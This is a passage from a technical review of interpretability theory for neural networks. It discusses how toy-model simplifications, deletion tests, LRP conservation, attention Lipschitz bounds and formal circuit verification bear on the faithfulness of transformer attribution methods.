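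In this limit, however, the hidden layers barely change during training. The network fits the data using the features its random initial weights provide, whereas networks in practice learn new features. The kernel theory therefore often overestimates how many training examples a network needs, and Simon and colleagues suggest that this is not the right infinite-width limit to study. If the weights of the last layer start out smaller, an infinitely wide network does learn features.

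The scale of a network's output, as well as its width, affects which kind of training occurs. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a network of 200 ReLU units learned to imitate one with three units. When they multiplied the network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and turned toward the directions of the three target units. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the training error still fell.

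The linearized theory may still describe some practical cases, since recent evidence suggests that fine-tuning changes a language model almost linearly. But the theory can't support an explanation method that is supposed to find features created by training, because training creates none in the limit.

### A shared mechanism

Deep linear networks are much less realistic than the networks behind the kernel theory, but one of their predictions has carried over well. A deep linear network has several layers and no nonlinear functions between them:

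f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x

It can compute only linear functions of its input. Its training is nonlinear, though, because the layers' weights multiply each other. With two layers and a single pattern in the data, the network's strength on that pattern is a = w₁w₂, and training should bring it to some value s. If the two weights start out equal, training in very small steps on the error ½(s − a)² gives

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

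The factor a makes learning slow at first and then faster. Starting from a = 0.01, a pattern with s = 4 is half learned at time 0.75, and one with s = 1 at time 2.30. When the strong pattern is half learned, the weak one has reached 4% of its final strength. A single linear layer can compute the same functions, but it follows da/dt = s − a. Starting from zero, it half learns both patterns at time 0.69. So the order of learning comes from the multiplication of weights across layers.

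In 2014, Saxe and colleagues showed that the training of a deep linear network separates into independent equations if the inputs are uncorrelated and the initial weights are aligned with the task. Simon and colleagues report that nonlinear networks behave similarly, often learning simpler functions before more complex ones. This claim is looser than the theorem, since "simpler" does not always mean "stronger". But researchers have observed the pattern in networks that the theorem does not cover.

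Although no practical network converges to a deep linear one, the kernel theory does describe a true limit of real architectures. But the kernel theory makes the network linear in its parameters, which removes the feature learning that many people wanted to understand. Deep linear networks leave out the nonlinear functions, which restricts what they can compute, but they keep the multiplication of weights that produces the order of learning. A simplification should therefore be judged by whether it keeps the property the claim is about. Deep linear networks also had the advantage of a prediction that others could test.

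The same reasoning makes deep linear networks a poor basis for lemmas about attribution, because they are linear in the input and the main attribution methods agree on linear functions. Deep linear networks have successfully predicted the order of learning, but that success doesn't help us decide which attribution method to believe for a transformer.

A simple model can also reproduce an effect without containing the mechanism that causes it in the full network. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two tasks, one of which came up ten times as often as the other. The network began to progress rapidly on the rare task only after it had learned the common one. The rare task took about twice as long to learn, although its frequency would suggest ten times as long.

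To explain this, they built a model in which each skill is a direction in the space of parameters and all skills contribute independently to the training error. The effect appeared robustly when they trained the model with SignGD, which uses only the sign of each component of the gradient. The common task has the larger gradient, so it determines nearly all the signs until the network has learned it. With ordinary gradient descent, the learning time for the rare task kept growing as the task became rarer. Adam, a more widely used training algorithm, gave results in between.

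But the original network was trained with Adam. SignGD is a special case of Adam, so the explanation is plausible, but something the simple model leaves out may also have contributed. Competition over signs is a different mechanism from the multiplication of weights in deep linear networks. Both make a network learn one thing after another, so seeing a real network learn this way does not show which mechanism is at work.

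### How something could work and how it does work

Philosophers of science have discussed the same problem in other fields. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, distinguish embedded toy models, which belong to a well-confirmed general theory, from autonomous ones, which do not. A model of the Sun and a single planet is embedded in Newtonian mechanics. It ignores the other planets, but scientists can use the theory to add them and correct the orbit. They can therefore treat the simple model as approximately true and use it to explain how the planet actually moves.

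Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is autonomous, meaning that it isn't based on an established theory. Agents of two colours live on a grid, and each moves if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours share its colour. The grid soon becomes segregated, even though every agent would stay in a mixed neighbourhood. This shows how segregation could arise without strongly racist attitudes, but not that segregation in Chicago did arise that way. The model leaves out income and other influences, and no established theory describes how they would combine with the agents' preferences.

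Reutlinger and colleagues still consider such "how-possibly" explanations valuable. Schelling's model refutes the claim that segregation must result from racism, much as a small counterexample refutes a claim about all networks. A simple model can also lead to a better one. In one model of incomes, agents meet in pairs, pool all their money and divide it at random. A later version let them keep some savings and matched real income data more closely.

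Researchers know the equations of the full transformer exactly, so when a lemma covers only one attention layer, they can specify what it leaves out, put it back and recalculate. This lets them check claims about what a network with given weights computes. But the equations alone don't determine which weights training will produce, and no well-confirmed general theory does so yet. A lemma about how an attention method behaves in trained transformers may therefore show only how the method could succeed, unless its author checks that the trained weights satisfy the lemma's assumptions.

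Even when the equations of a full network are known, someone still has to work out whether a simple model's result holds for them. An author who proves a result without residual connections could add them and try to prove it again. If the proof still works, leaving them out was harmless; if it fails, the author has learned that the result depends on them.

A toy model can also test a theory's definitions, in which case the result doesn't have to carry over to a full network. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025) describes how proponents of integrated information theory use networks of three to six units to check whether its mathematics is coherent, and how such examples have led them to revise the theory. Similarly, the four-input model of Shanklin and colleagues shows that three criteria for faithfulness conflict, and this holds whether or not any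 transformer resembles the model.

### The argument from precedent

An author may also justify a simplification by pointing out that earlier theoretical papers used it. This is a good argument only if somebody has tested the simplification for the same kind of claim. Otherwise, its earlier use shows only that it makes proofs easier.

Precedents include the solvable models that Simon and colleagues list, which use Gaussian inputs, quadratic activation functions and various forms of attention. Each model captures part of how nonlinear networks learn, but Simon and colleagues note that no unified framework has emerged. The kernel limit has a large literature, but that literature does not make a claim about learned features more credible. The successes they describe mostly concern averages, such as the error on a whole test set, while an attribution concerns one prediction, so a theory can get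 the average right and still be wrong about most individual inputs.

Treating attention weights as constants causes an error for "film" in the review "superb film", even though this simplification has a long precedent in LRP.

### Tests on synthetic data

Since the other arguments often leave gaps, most papers add experiments. In one common design, researchers generate data from a known rule, train a model on it and check whether the explanation recovers the rule. The rule might be that only certain words affect the label, or that each word has a fixed weight. This test can reveal errors in a method's derivation or software that nobody would notice on real text.

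However, the trained model may not follow the rule that describes the data. For example, the transformers that Leemann and colleagues trained on sums of word weights did not learn to add. An explanation that returned the original weights would have passed the test but misdescribed the transformers. Suppressor variables cause the opposite problem, because a test based on the data may penalize a method for correctly reporting that the model uses them.

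Researchers can avoid this mismatch by setting the network's weights by hand, so they know what it computes. But the network is then no longer a trained one, and a method may pass only because the difficult parts of real networks are missing. Even if a trained model learns the rule perfectly, a vocabulary of ten independent words lacks negation, idioms and the correlations between words in natural language. Success on synthetic data shows that a method can give correct answers, but not how often it will do so on the texts an auditor cares about.

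### Deletion tests

On real data, where the correct scores are unknown, researchers usually rely on deletion tests such as comprehensiveness. These tests have the advantage of checking a lemma on the full network, but they have two serious problems.

The altered inputs may be unlike the training data, which is the reason for Madsen and colleagues' validity condition. The result also depends on how the researchers remove a word, as it did for "film".

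Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, dealt with this by averaging over three kinds of removal: deleting a token, setting the attention it receives to zero, and replacing it with a mask. The average depends less on any one kind of removal. But it can hide disagreement among the three, and there is no reason to think that averaging over three unnatural inputs gives the result a natural input would.

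Their main concern was that standard tests overlook the sign of a feature's effect. They removed the feature with the largest score in absolute value and checked whether the model's confidence changed in the direction the score implied. For example, in one review, attention gives "film" a large positive weight, but removing the word raises the model's confidence, so attention fails the test. Four widely used measures could not detect such failures. In experiments with nine explanation methods on nine datasets, most often got the sign wrong, and raw attention was among the worst.

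Liu, Li and colleagues identified the complexity of the model's architecture as one of the main factors behind these failures. This is direct evidence that a method that works on a simple architecture may not work on a more complex one. However, their test checks only the sign of the highest-scoring feature, so a method could pass it and still be wrong about everything else.

Deletion tests also disagree with each other. In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) studied ten methods for explaining transformers that classify images. Standard tests remove pixels cumulatively, so the lowest-ranked pixels are removed only after all the others. Wu and colleagues instead divided the pixels into equal groups by rank, replaced one group at a time with the image's average value, and measured how much the model's confidence dropped.

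They then compare every pair of groups. If the group with the higher total score also causes at least as large a drop, they add the difference between the two scores to the explanation's tally. Otherwise they subtract it. They then divide the tally by the sum of all the differences. Suppose three groups have scores of 6, 3 and 1 and cause drops of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. The pairs contribute 3, 5 and −2, so the result is 6/10, or 0.6. A perfect ordering would give 1 and a completely reversed one −1.

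The rank correlation between this measure and four standard ones was only 0.18 to 0.22, and the standard measures had an average correlation of 0.48 with each other. A good result on one deletion test therefore doesn't show that a method would do well on the others. The low correlation also doesn't show which measure is right. Wu and colleagues report that common tests fail to distinguish some leading methods from random scores, which is a serious weakness in a test of faithfulness. Their own measure also replaces parts of the image, so it doesn't solve the problem of unnatural inputs.

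### A correction for language models

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies a flaw in two tests meant to reduce these problems. Both tests require an explanation's scores to be between 0 and 1 and use them as probabilities. One test keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, so the model's output should change little if the explanation is good. The other removes each word with that probability, so the output should change a lot if the explanation is good. Removing a word means setting its embedding to zero. Both tests measure how much the probabilities of all possible next tokens change, relative to the change from removing every word.

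A method with higher average scores keeps more words in the first test and removes more in the second, which can improve its results without improving its ranking of the words. On film reviews, random scores kept an expected 80 words, while gradient-based methods kept about 20. Random scores got 0.132 on the first test, well above DeepLIFT's 0.087. Only Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan propose in the same paper, did better, at 0.138, and it kept 62 words.

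To correct this, they raise all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that the average equals a target π. If two words have scores of 0.8 and 0.6 and the target is 0.5, squaring the scores gives 0.64 and 0.36, which average 0.5. This preserves the ranking and lets all methods keep or remove the same number of words on average. Huang and Chan repeat the tests for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarize each method by the area under the resulting curve.

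They applied the corrected tests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using three classification datasets and two in which the model writes longer text. The table shows averages over the five datasets for selected methods. Each cell gives the results for the two models in the same order, and higher is better.

| Method | Keeping high-scoring words | Removing high-scoring words |
|---|---|---|
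| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 and 0.454 | 0.919 and 0.520 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 and 0.460 | 0.887 and 0.517 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 and 0.467 | 0.878 and 0.493 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.504 and 0.458 | 0.864 and 0.499 |
| Attention in the last layer | 0.493 and 0.461 | 0.768 and 0.507 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 and 0.463 | 0.766 and 0.516 |
| Random scores | 0.427 and 0.365 | 0.779 and 0.499 |

The correction works as intended in the first column, where random scores now do worst on both models. In the second column, random scores on one model still beat attention and Value Zeroing, which zeroes a token's representation and measures the effect. On the other model, they beat gradient times input and tie with Integrated Gradients.

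On both models, Huang and Chan's method, Grad-ELLM, ranks first of the nine they tested when high-scoring words are removed, but seventh when those words are kept. Its lead in the removal test depends on one dataset, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Without BoolQ, Value Zeroing would have the best removal average on both models, with 0.57 against Grad-ELLM's 0.55 on one and 0.528 against 0.526 on the other.

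Huang and Chan acknowledge that methods outperform random scores only when π is above about 0.5. They can't tell whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the methods rank the top words badly. They also concede that zeroed embeddings may still differ from anything in natural text. The correction removes one unfair advantage and makes comparisons between methods more meaningful, but the tests are still not a reliable measure of faithfulness.

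They also describe a version of the tests that keeps the attention weights fixed at those for the original text. Removing "film" from "superb film" then has no effect, because the value of "film" is zero. A method that treats attention as constant would look perfect on this version, even though the word has a large effect when the model recalculates its attention. When a test relies on the same simplification as a lemma, agreement between them is not independent evidence that the lemma carries over.

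### Simplified versions of a trained model

Researchers can test a simplification more directly by applying it to a trained model and comparing the simplified model with the original. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested several simplifications this way, including one that keeps only the strongest directions of variation in the attention keys and queries. Analysts often study such simplified versions because they are easier to understand.

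The simplified models behaved much like the originals on data similar to the training data. On other kinds of data, their behavior diverged, and the original often generalized better than its simplified version. This is surprising because classical learning theory suggests that simpler models should generalize better. Friedman and colleagues also found gaps when they tested models on programming languages absent from training.

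A simplified model can behave like the original on familiar texts but differ on new ones. Suppose a model's key vectors vary by 10 units in one direction and 0.1 in another on familiar texts. Dropping the second direction changes almost nothing on those texts. But if the keys vary by 5 units in that direction on a new kind of text, and the original model uses it, the simplified version will fail where the original succeeds. Someone who studied only the simplified version would wrongly conclude that the original can't handle such texts.

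This weakens any argument that a lemma carries over to the full network because its simplification barely changes the model's accuracy. The comparison between the simplified and full models has to include the inputs the author wants the explanation to cover, especially the rare ones that interest an auditor.

A later result gives more support for using small models as substitutes for large ones. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) examines whether training data affects small and large language models in the same way. The small models' predictions were often highly correlated with those of the large models, in many cases even for individual test examples. This held on HellaSwag and COPA, where the small models did no better than guessing.

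Here the small models were useful for predicting how a choice of training data would affect a larger model. But a small model that performs at chance evidently does not solve the task the way the large model does, so explaining its outputs could not replace explaining the large model's.

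## Why there is so little theory for transformer explanations

Theory about explanation methods is not scarce in general. Sarpong and Commey surveyed 105 papers, of which 56 introduce a method, 26 characterize methods by axioms and 20 deal with evaluation, with some counted more than once. They chose papers for their role in a taxonomy and stopped searching in April 2025, so these numbers don't measure how much theory the field produces. But they do show that axiomatic work exists, and some of its results, such as the completeness of Integrated Gradients, already cover transformers.

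Few theorems account for the parts of a transformer and show that an explanation method's scores reflect what the network computes.

### What theorists have proved so far

Most proofs about transformers remove some parts or hold them constant. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies two layers and assumes that the first passes on only what the task requires. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) treats attention weights as constants so that LRP conserves relevance, meaning that each layer passes on as much as it receives.

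| Result | What it keeps | What it removes or freezes | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axioms for Integrated Gradients | The whole network | Nothing | The scores sum to the change from the baseline |
| Lopardo and colleagues | One attention layer with softmax | Residual connections, normalization, feed-forward layers | A formula for the gradient |
| Leemann and colleagues | Any number of layers | Positional embeddings | Such a network cannot add up word weights |
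| Wen and colleagues | Two layers with normalization | Most of what the first layer could do | Very different attention patterns solve the same task |
| You and colleagues | Multiplication of inputs | Softmax | AttnLRP's scores depend on the order of multiplication |
| Ali and colleagues | Attention and normalization, one at a time | Attention weights and standard deviations | LRP conserves relevance |

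*Revisiting LRP* (2025) also covers positional embeddings. If a model adds a position vector to each word's embedding, both vectors receive relevance. If the word accounts for 3 points of the output and its position for 2, reporting only the word's share makes the scores sum to 2 points less than the output. For models that encode position inside the attention step, the paper proves that its own rules conserve relevance. Another lemma states that existing LRP rules have low faithfulness in such models, but it relies on an example in "simplified settings". Such an example can show that the existing rules sometimes fail, but not how faithful they are in general.

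None of these results shows, for a class of transformers with all their parts, that the scores lie within a stated distance of the effect of removing a word. "Scarce" is accurate for such theorems, leaving aside proofs about a single trained network, but less accurate for negative results, which make up half the table. More recent theory, such as the 2026 papers by Shanklin et al. and Caraker et al., concerns attribution in general rather than transformers. You et al. likewise describe the axiomatic properties of methods like LRP as underexplored, especially for modern architectures.

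Researchers have demonstrated several obstacles to developing theory for transformer explanations, but the idea that these obstacles explain why so few people publish proofs is mostly inference.

### Softmax and depth

Proofs about older networks often use the fact that ReLU networks are piecewise linear. Near a given input, each ReLU is either on or off, and the network is a linear function until one of them switches. If the network has no bias terms, doubling the input doubles the output, and gradient times input sums exactly to the output.

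Transformers are hard to analyse partly because the softmax has no linear pieces and makes attention weights depend on one another. If every token in a 200-token text can attend to every other, a head has 200 × 200 = 40,000 attention weights. Changing one token changes its key, which is in the softmax denominator for all 200 queries. This generally changes all 40,000 weights, so an author can't analyse the effect of one word without describing the rest of the text.

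Linear approximations don't solve this. Suppose two tokens both have a raw score of 5, so each has a weight of ½. Replacing one token's embedding with zeros lowers its raw score to 0 and its weight to about 0.007. The slope of the softmax at the starting point is ¼, so a linear approximation predicts that the weight will fall by 1.25, to −0.75, but weights can't be negative.

You et al. suspect that errors of this kind are one reason AttnLRP agrees poorly with leave-one-out scores. They suspect another reason is that the softmax produces equal positive weights when all raw scores are equal, and LRP distributes relevance according to these weights even if they reflect no evidence in the input. Their experiments do not separate these two explanations.

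The formulas grow quickly with depth. Lopardo and colleagues' gradient formula has two terms because their model has one layer. In a model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, information can pass through each layer by one of the heads or by the residual connection. That gives 13 ways through each layer and 13¹², or about 23 trillion, routes from input to output, even with constant attention weights and no feed-forward layers or normalization. If the attention weights can vary, the second layer's queries and keys depend on the first layer's softmax, and the third layer's depend on the second's.

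Existing methods therefore simplify the network before they explain it. Arras and colleagues describe one called ALTI-Logit, which treats attention weights and standard deviations as constants. It also does not trace the contributions of feed-forward blocks back any further.

A simple theorem is possible even though these formulas are complex. Leemann and colleagues could prove their result for any number of layers because the formulas become simple when a text repeats one token. A general theorem would need a simplification that also holds for ordinary text.

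### No useful bound on attention's sensitivity

To bound how errors grow through a network, we need a limit K on how much each layer can amplify them. A function with such a limit is called Lipschitz, and the smallest K is its Lipschitz constant. In *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove that standard attention has no such limit if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

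The simplest case of their proof represents each token by a single number. Suppose three tokens have the values 0, s and −s, and the raw score between two tokens is the product of their values. The token with the value 0 has a raw score of 0 with every token, so it attends to all three equally and its output is their average, 0. If its value rises slightly, its raw scores with the other two move apart, and attention shifts toward s. Its output changes at the rate

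(variance of the three values) + ⅓ = (2s² + 1)/3

This rate is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100, so no single K works for every s. When s = 100, raising the token's value from 0 to 0.1 moves its output from 0 to almost 100.

A trained transformer has a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length, so its inputs are bounded, and on bounded inputs attention does have a Lipschitz constant. The theorem therefore does not show that the model's sensitivity is unlimited on real text. Kim and colleagues point this out but warn that the constant may be too large to be useful. The range of inputs to each layer also depends on the parameters of earlier layers, which complicates the analysis.

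Bounds also multiply with depth, so a bound of 67 for each of 12 layers would give a bound of 67¹², or about 8 × 10²¹, for the whole network. The network's true Lipschitz constant could be far smaller, but computing it exactly is NP-hard even for fully connected networks. For real models, then, the obstacle that Kim and colleagues demonstrate is that the available bounds are too large to be useful.

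They also show that a different form of attention avoids the problem. It calculates raw scores from the squared distance between a query and a key instead of their product, and uses the same learned map for both. This version is Lipschitz on inputs of any size. Under one way of measuring changes, its constant grows at most logarithmically with the length of the text.

Performance suffered little in their test, which used a fixed learning rate to train models to predict the next character of a text. Standard attention reached a test loss of 1.017, where lower is better, and failed to train with more than ten layers. The new version trained with up to 18 layers and reached 1.008. A stricter version, in which attention can only shrink differences between inputs, performed worse. With two layers its loss was 1.246, compared with 1.061 for standard attention, and it needed 16 layers to reach 1.029.

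Theorists can therefore get a better bound by changing the architecture, at least for small models. But a theorem about distance-based attention does not explain the models that people already use, most of which rely on the dot product.

### How attention and normalization break conservation

Conservation is easier to analyse than a bound on the whole network because an author can check it one component at a time. Ali and colleagues do this for gradient times input, which they rewrite as an LRP rule. If a component turns inputs x_i into outputs y_j, the rule is

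R(x_i) = Σ_j (∂y_j/∂x_i)(x_i/y_j) R(y_j)

where R is relevance. The component conserves relevance if the R(x_i) sum to the same total as the R(y_j).

Scaling gives a quick way to see when this holds. The sum of gradient times input over all inputs is the rate at which the output changes when every input grows by the same percentage. If doubling a component's inputs doubles its outputs, as in a linear layer without a bias, the component conserves relevance. Normalization divides by the standard deviation, so doubling its inputs leaves its outputs almost unchanged, and the total relevance falls to nearly zero. In Ali and colleagues' formula,

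Σ R(x_i) = ε/(ε + Var[x]) × Σ R(y_j)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, only 0.001% of the total survives. Individual scores can still be large, but the positive and negative ones nearly cancel.

Attention fails differently. Doubling every embedding doubles the values, but it quadruples the raw scores, because each raw score multiplies a query by a key and both have doubled. The attention weights therefore change as well. For the one-layer classifier of Lopardo and colleagues, with raw scores z_t and values u_t, Ali and colleagues' result becomes

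total relevance = f + 2 Cov(z, u)

where the covariance gives each token a weight equal to its attention. In the review "superb film", the raw scores were 1.39 for "film" and 0 for "superb", the values 0 and 5, and the attention weights 0.8 and 0.2. The covariance is −1.11, so the relevance of the two words and the query sums to −1.22, although the output is 1.

Ali and colleagues state their formula for inputs and raw scores whose attention-weighted averages are zero. Taken literally, this assumption makes the formula nearly trivial, because the head's output is the weighted average of its inputs and would also be zero. However, the assumption is unnecessary, because the more general equation in their appendix reduces to the same formula without it.

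Their remedy, now standard in LRP for transformers, is to treat the attention weights and the standard deviations as constants, so that both components conserve relevance as linear layers do. To implement it, a programmer stops the software from differentiating through those terms and then computes gradient times input as usual. In their tests, this took 0.012 seconds per film review instead of 0.017.

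The explanation leaves out any effect that passes through the constant terms. The query receives no relevance, and "film" gets a score of zero even though it affects attention.

The same trade-off occurs with normalization. Suppose a network normalizes the numbers 3 and 1 and outputs the first result. Normalizing two unequal numbers always turns the larger into 1 and the smaller into −1 (ignoring ε), so the output is 1 and its gradient is zero. Gradient times input therefore gives scores of 0 and 0. Treating the standard deviation as constant improves the scores to 1.5 and −0.5, which correctly sum to 1. But they still don't match the effect of removing each input. Replacing the first number with zero lowers the output to −1, and replacing the second changes nothing, so the leave-one-out scores are 2 and 0.

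Ali and colleagues then tested the method on trained transformers. Its scores summed to nearly the output. For gradient times input, the sums were almost anticorrelated with the output on an image dataset. Ali and colleagues attribute their method's small errors to bias terms. Arras and colleagues note that this early implementation had no LRP rule for the activation functions in the feed-forward layers, which may also have contributed to the errors.

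The full method did best on all nine datasets in two further tests. One starts with a blank text, adds the highest-scoring words first and measures the model's probability for the correct class. The other removes the lowest-scoring words first and measures the error this causes in the model's output. These are the results for two sets of film reviews:

| Terms treated as constant | SST-2: adding (high is good) | SST-2: removing (low is good) | IMDB: adding (high is good) | IMDB: removing (low is good) |
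|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (gradient times input) | 0.847 | 2.10 | 0.920 | 0.87 |
| Attention weights | 0.855 | 2.02 | 0.911 | 0.77 |
| Standard deviations | 0.907 | 1.78 | 0.935 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.908 | 1.56 | 0.939 | 0.65 |

Most of the improvement comes from treating the standard deviations in normalization as constant. Treating the attention weights as constant, which hides the competition between words for attention, contributed less. On its own, it made the adding test result slightly worse on IMDB. Once the standard deviations were constant, it improved the adding test result on SST-2 by only 0.001, though it helped more in the removal test.

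AttnLRP makes the opposite trade. It sends relevance through the softmax, but Arras and colleagues point out that its softmax rule does not conserve relevance. They defend this by comparing the softmax to a layer with a bias, because the softmax produces non-zero weights even when all the raw scores are zero. These two examples do not prove that every method must give something up.

Some remedies from image classifiers don't carry over to transformers either. LRP can give different scores for equivalent networks with batch normalization, which many image classifiers use. Researchers solved this, as You et al. describe, by merging the normalization step with the layer before it. That works because batch normalization uses fixed statistics after training. Layer normalization recalculates them for every input, so it can't be merged into a fixed layer. You et al. suggest treating larger attention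 blocks as single units instead, but leave this to future work.

### Many networks for the same task

It is also hard to prove what a trained transformer's attention will look like, because training may lead to any of many solutions and the task alone does not determine which. Wen and colleagues studied this problem with Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets, such as "[()]" but not "([)]". The model reads the beginning of a string and predicts the next bracket. After "[()", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is "]", so the model has to identify the last unmatched opening bracket.

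The textbook algorithm for matching brackets keeps the unmatched ones on a stack. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that behaved this way, attending mainly to the last unmatched bracket. Wen and colleagues asked whether a successful transformer must have such heads.

They considered a two-layer transformer whose first layer outputs only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. They proved that, under mild conditions, such a network can predict optimally on strings of every length only if its second layer satisfies a balance condition. For each matching pair, the raw attention score of the opening bracket minus that of the closing bracket must be the same whichever closing bracket supplies the query. If "(" gets twice as much attention as its partner when one closing bracket supplies the query, it must get twice as much when any other does. The value vector of ")" can then point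 in the opposite direction and be twice as long, so the two contributions cancel.

The proof uses an idea from formal language theory. Inserting the pair "()" a thousand times into the beginning of a string doesn't change the correct prediction, because every inserted bracket has a partner. But if the pair's contributions to the attention output do not cancel, they eventually outweigh everything else, and the network can no longer identify the last unmatched bracket. In an optimal network, the contributions must therefore cancel.

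The condition is also sufficient if the first layer's vectors are linearly independent in a certain sense and the feed-forward part is large enough. Wen and colleagues use a six-layer feed-forward part in their construction.

Uniform attention meets the condition. In "[()", suppose "[" contributes a vector a, "(" contributes b and ")" contributes −b. The average points in the direction of a, and normalization removes the effect of the string's length. The feed-forward part can then detect that "[" is still open. The network works perfectly, but its attention weights contain no information about which bracket matters.

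Wen and colleagues conclude that a layer's attention can be "nearly randomized" while the network still works. But the balance condition is still a restriction, and raw scores chosen entirely at random would usually violate it. They also prove an approximate version for strings of limited length. Another theorem shows that pruning a sufficiently large random transformer can approximate any given transformer, so a single component may not reveal what the whole network does.

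Experiments by Wen and colleagues show that training produces such solutions. Two-layer models with at least 97% accuracy typically did not have the stack-like pattern, with or without positional embeddings. This held across many data distributions and variations of the architecture. Models with more balanced attention generalized better, and adding a penalty for imbalance during training improved performance on longer strings.

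This is strong evidence against a theorem that would infer a model's attention pattern from its accuracy on a task, but weaker evidence against explanation methods in general. A faithful explanation has to reflect the model, and uniform attention weights accurately describe what that layer does, even though they are uninformative. Wen and colleagues write that uniform attention violates faithfulness because it does not reflect the structure of the task, which is a different requirement. Someone with a particular network's weights can still calculate how its output depends on each bracket, and Wen and colleagues accept that their results don't contradict attempts to work out the complete algorithm of one model.

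Removal tests are a problem when many different networks can solve the same task. Deleting "(" from "[()" leaves "[)", which cannot occur in the training data. Two networks that both predict valid strings perfectly may respond differently to "[)", so the task does not determine their leave-one-out scores. A theorem about those scores needs assumptions about the network's weights as well as its accuracy.

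### Methods before problems

The mathematics may not be the only cause. Haufe and colleagues blame "algorithm-first" development, in which researchers design a method and then look for datasets and models on which it appears useful. Because they choose which experiments to run and report, the successes may be coincidental. Nobody can prove that a method produces correct explanations until someone defines what a correct explanation is. Haufe and colleagues give the example of LIME, whose inventors never defined which features it ought to highlight, so in effect the important features were whichever ones LIME highlighted.

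The charge is partly unfair to LIME, which solves a stated problem, fitting a linear model to the network's outputs near one input. But LIME lacks a reason to regard that model's coefficients as the correct explanation. The charge does not apply to Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues developed from axioms, or to the version of LRP that Ali and colleagues derived from conservation.

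In work on LRP for transformers, theory has often arrived after the method. Researchers were applying LRP to transformers by 2019, and Ali and colleagues published their analysis of conservation in 2022. According to Arras and colleagues, two earlier versions, both from 2021, do not conserve relevance within the attention layer. AttnLRP followed in 2024, and You and colleagues proved only in 2025 that its rule for products violates implementation invariance. These few cases cannot show how common the pattern is.

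Haufe and colleagues propose that researchers first ask what users need to know, turn that into a formal problem, and only then design, analyse and test a method. They admit that nobody can formally prove that a formal problem captures what users want, and that formally verifying a method may sometimes be infeasible. Their proposal would also have to deal with the many competing definitions of faithfulness. Madsen and colleagues note that most papers still define faithfulness informally or through particular tests.

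Changes in architecture may also discourage theorists. To apply ALTI-Logit to the Llama models, Arras and colleagues had to adapt it to a different normalization step and a different form of attention. They did not adapt it to BERT because that would have required a substantial redesign. A theorem that depends on the same details would need similar revision, but it is only a guess that this has deterred anyone.

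Another possible cause is that benchmark results take less work than proofs and bring more recognition. The difference in work is plausible. At the speed that Ali and colleagues report, a test that removes words in ten steps from each of the 11,844 reviews in SST-2 would need about 47 minutes for the model's predictions, whereas nobody can predict how long it will take to prove a theorem about a deep transformer. But not all proofs take much work, since those in Ali and colleagues' paper fill about two pages of calculus.

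The claim about recognition is still conjecture. Leading machine learning conferences accepted the papers by Kim, Ali, Wen and their colleagues, so such theory can be published. But accepted papers don't include the proofs that researchers abandoned or never attempted. Testing the claim would require data on submissions, such as whether papers with theorems fare better or worse in review than similar papers with only benchmarks.

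## Proofs about the trained network itself

Researchers can also prove something about the trained network itself, for every input in a stated set. Such a proof applies only to that network, but researchers don't have to argue that a result from a simpler network carries over to it. Current methods can handle only small networks or narrow sets of inputs.

### Bounding a network over a region of inputs

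A neural network verifier is a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a property of the output, and tries to prove that the property holds everywhere in the region. It works out, layer by layer, how large and how small each neuron's value can get, because the region usually contains infinitely many inputs and the verifier can't run the network on each of them.

For example, a model might compute f(x) = ReLU(x) + 0.1·ReLU(x − 1), and someone might claim that the first term alone explains its behaviour. For x between 0 and 2, the second term lies between 0 and 0.1, so leaving it out changes the output by at most 0.1. Testing only x = 0.5 would show no difference between the model and its first term.

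A crude verifier would miss this. It would calculate that the model's output lies between 0 and 2.1 and the first term between 0 and 2, which proves only that they differ by at most 2.1. Better verifiers track how both quantities depend on x and split the region into smaller pieces when the bounds are too loose. If they run out of time, they report that the answer is unknown.

### Circuits that provably match the model

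A circuit is a subset of a network's components that supposedly carries out some behaviour. Researchers usually test one by fixing all the other components at a constant, such as zero or their average values, and checking on a few examples that the output stays about the same. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace this check with a proof of one or both of two properties:

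- **Input robustness:** for every input within a distance ε of the examples, the circuit's output is within a tolerance δ of the model's. To prove this, they connect the model and a copy of the circuit to the same input and have the verifier bound the difference between the outputs.
- **Patching robustness:** the circuit's output on the examples stays within δ of the model's even if the other components take any values that inputs in the region could give them.

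They start with the whole network and try to remove one component at a time, keeping a removal only if the verifier certifies the smaller circuit. For comparison, they ran the same search with a check on the example images alone, which took less than a second per circuit. These are the average results for input robustness:

| Task | Components in the network | Circuit checked on examples: size | Share of these that are robust | Certified circuit: size | Time to certify |
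|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

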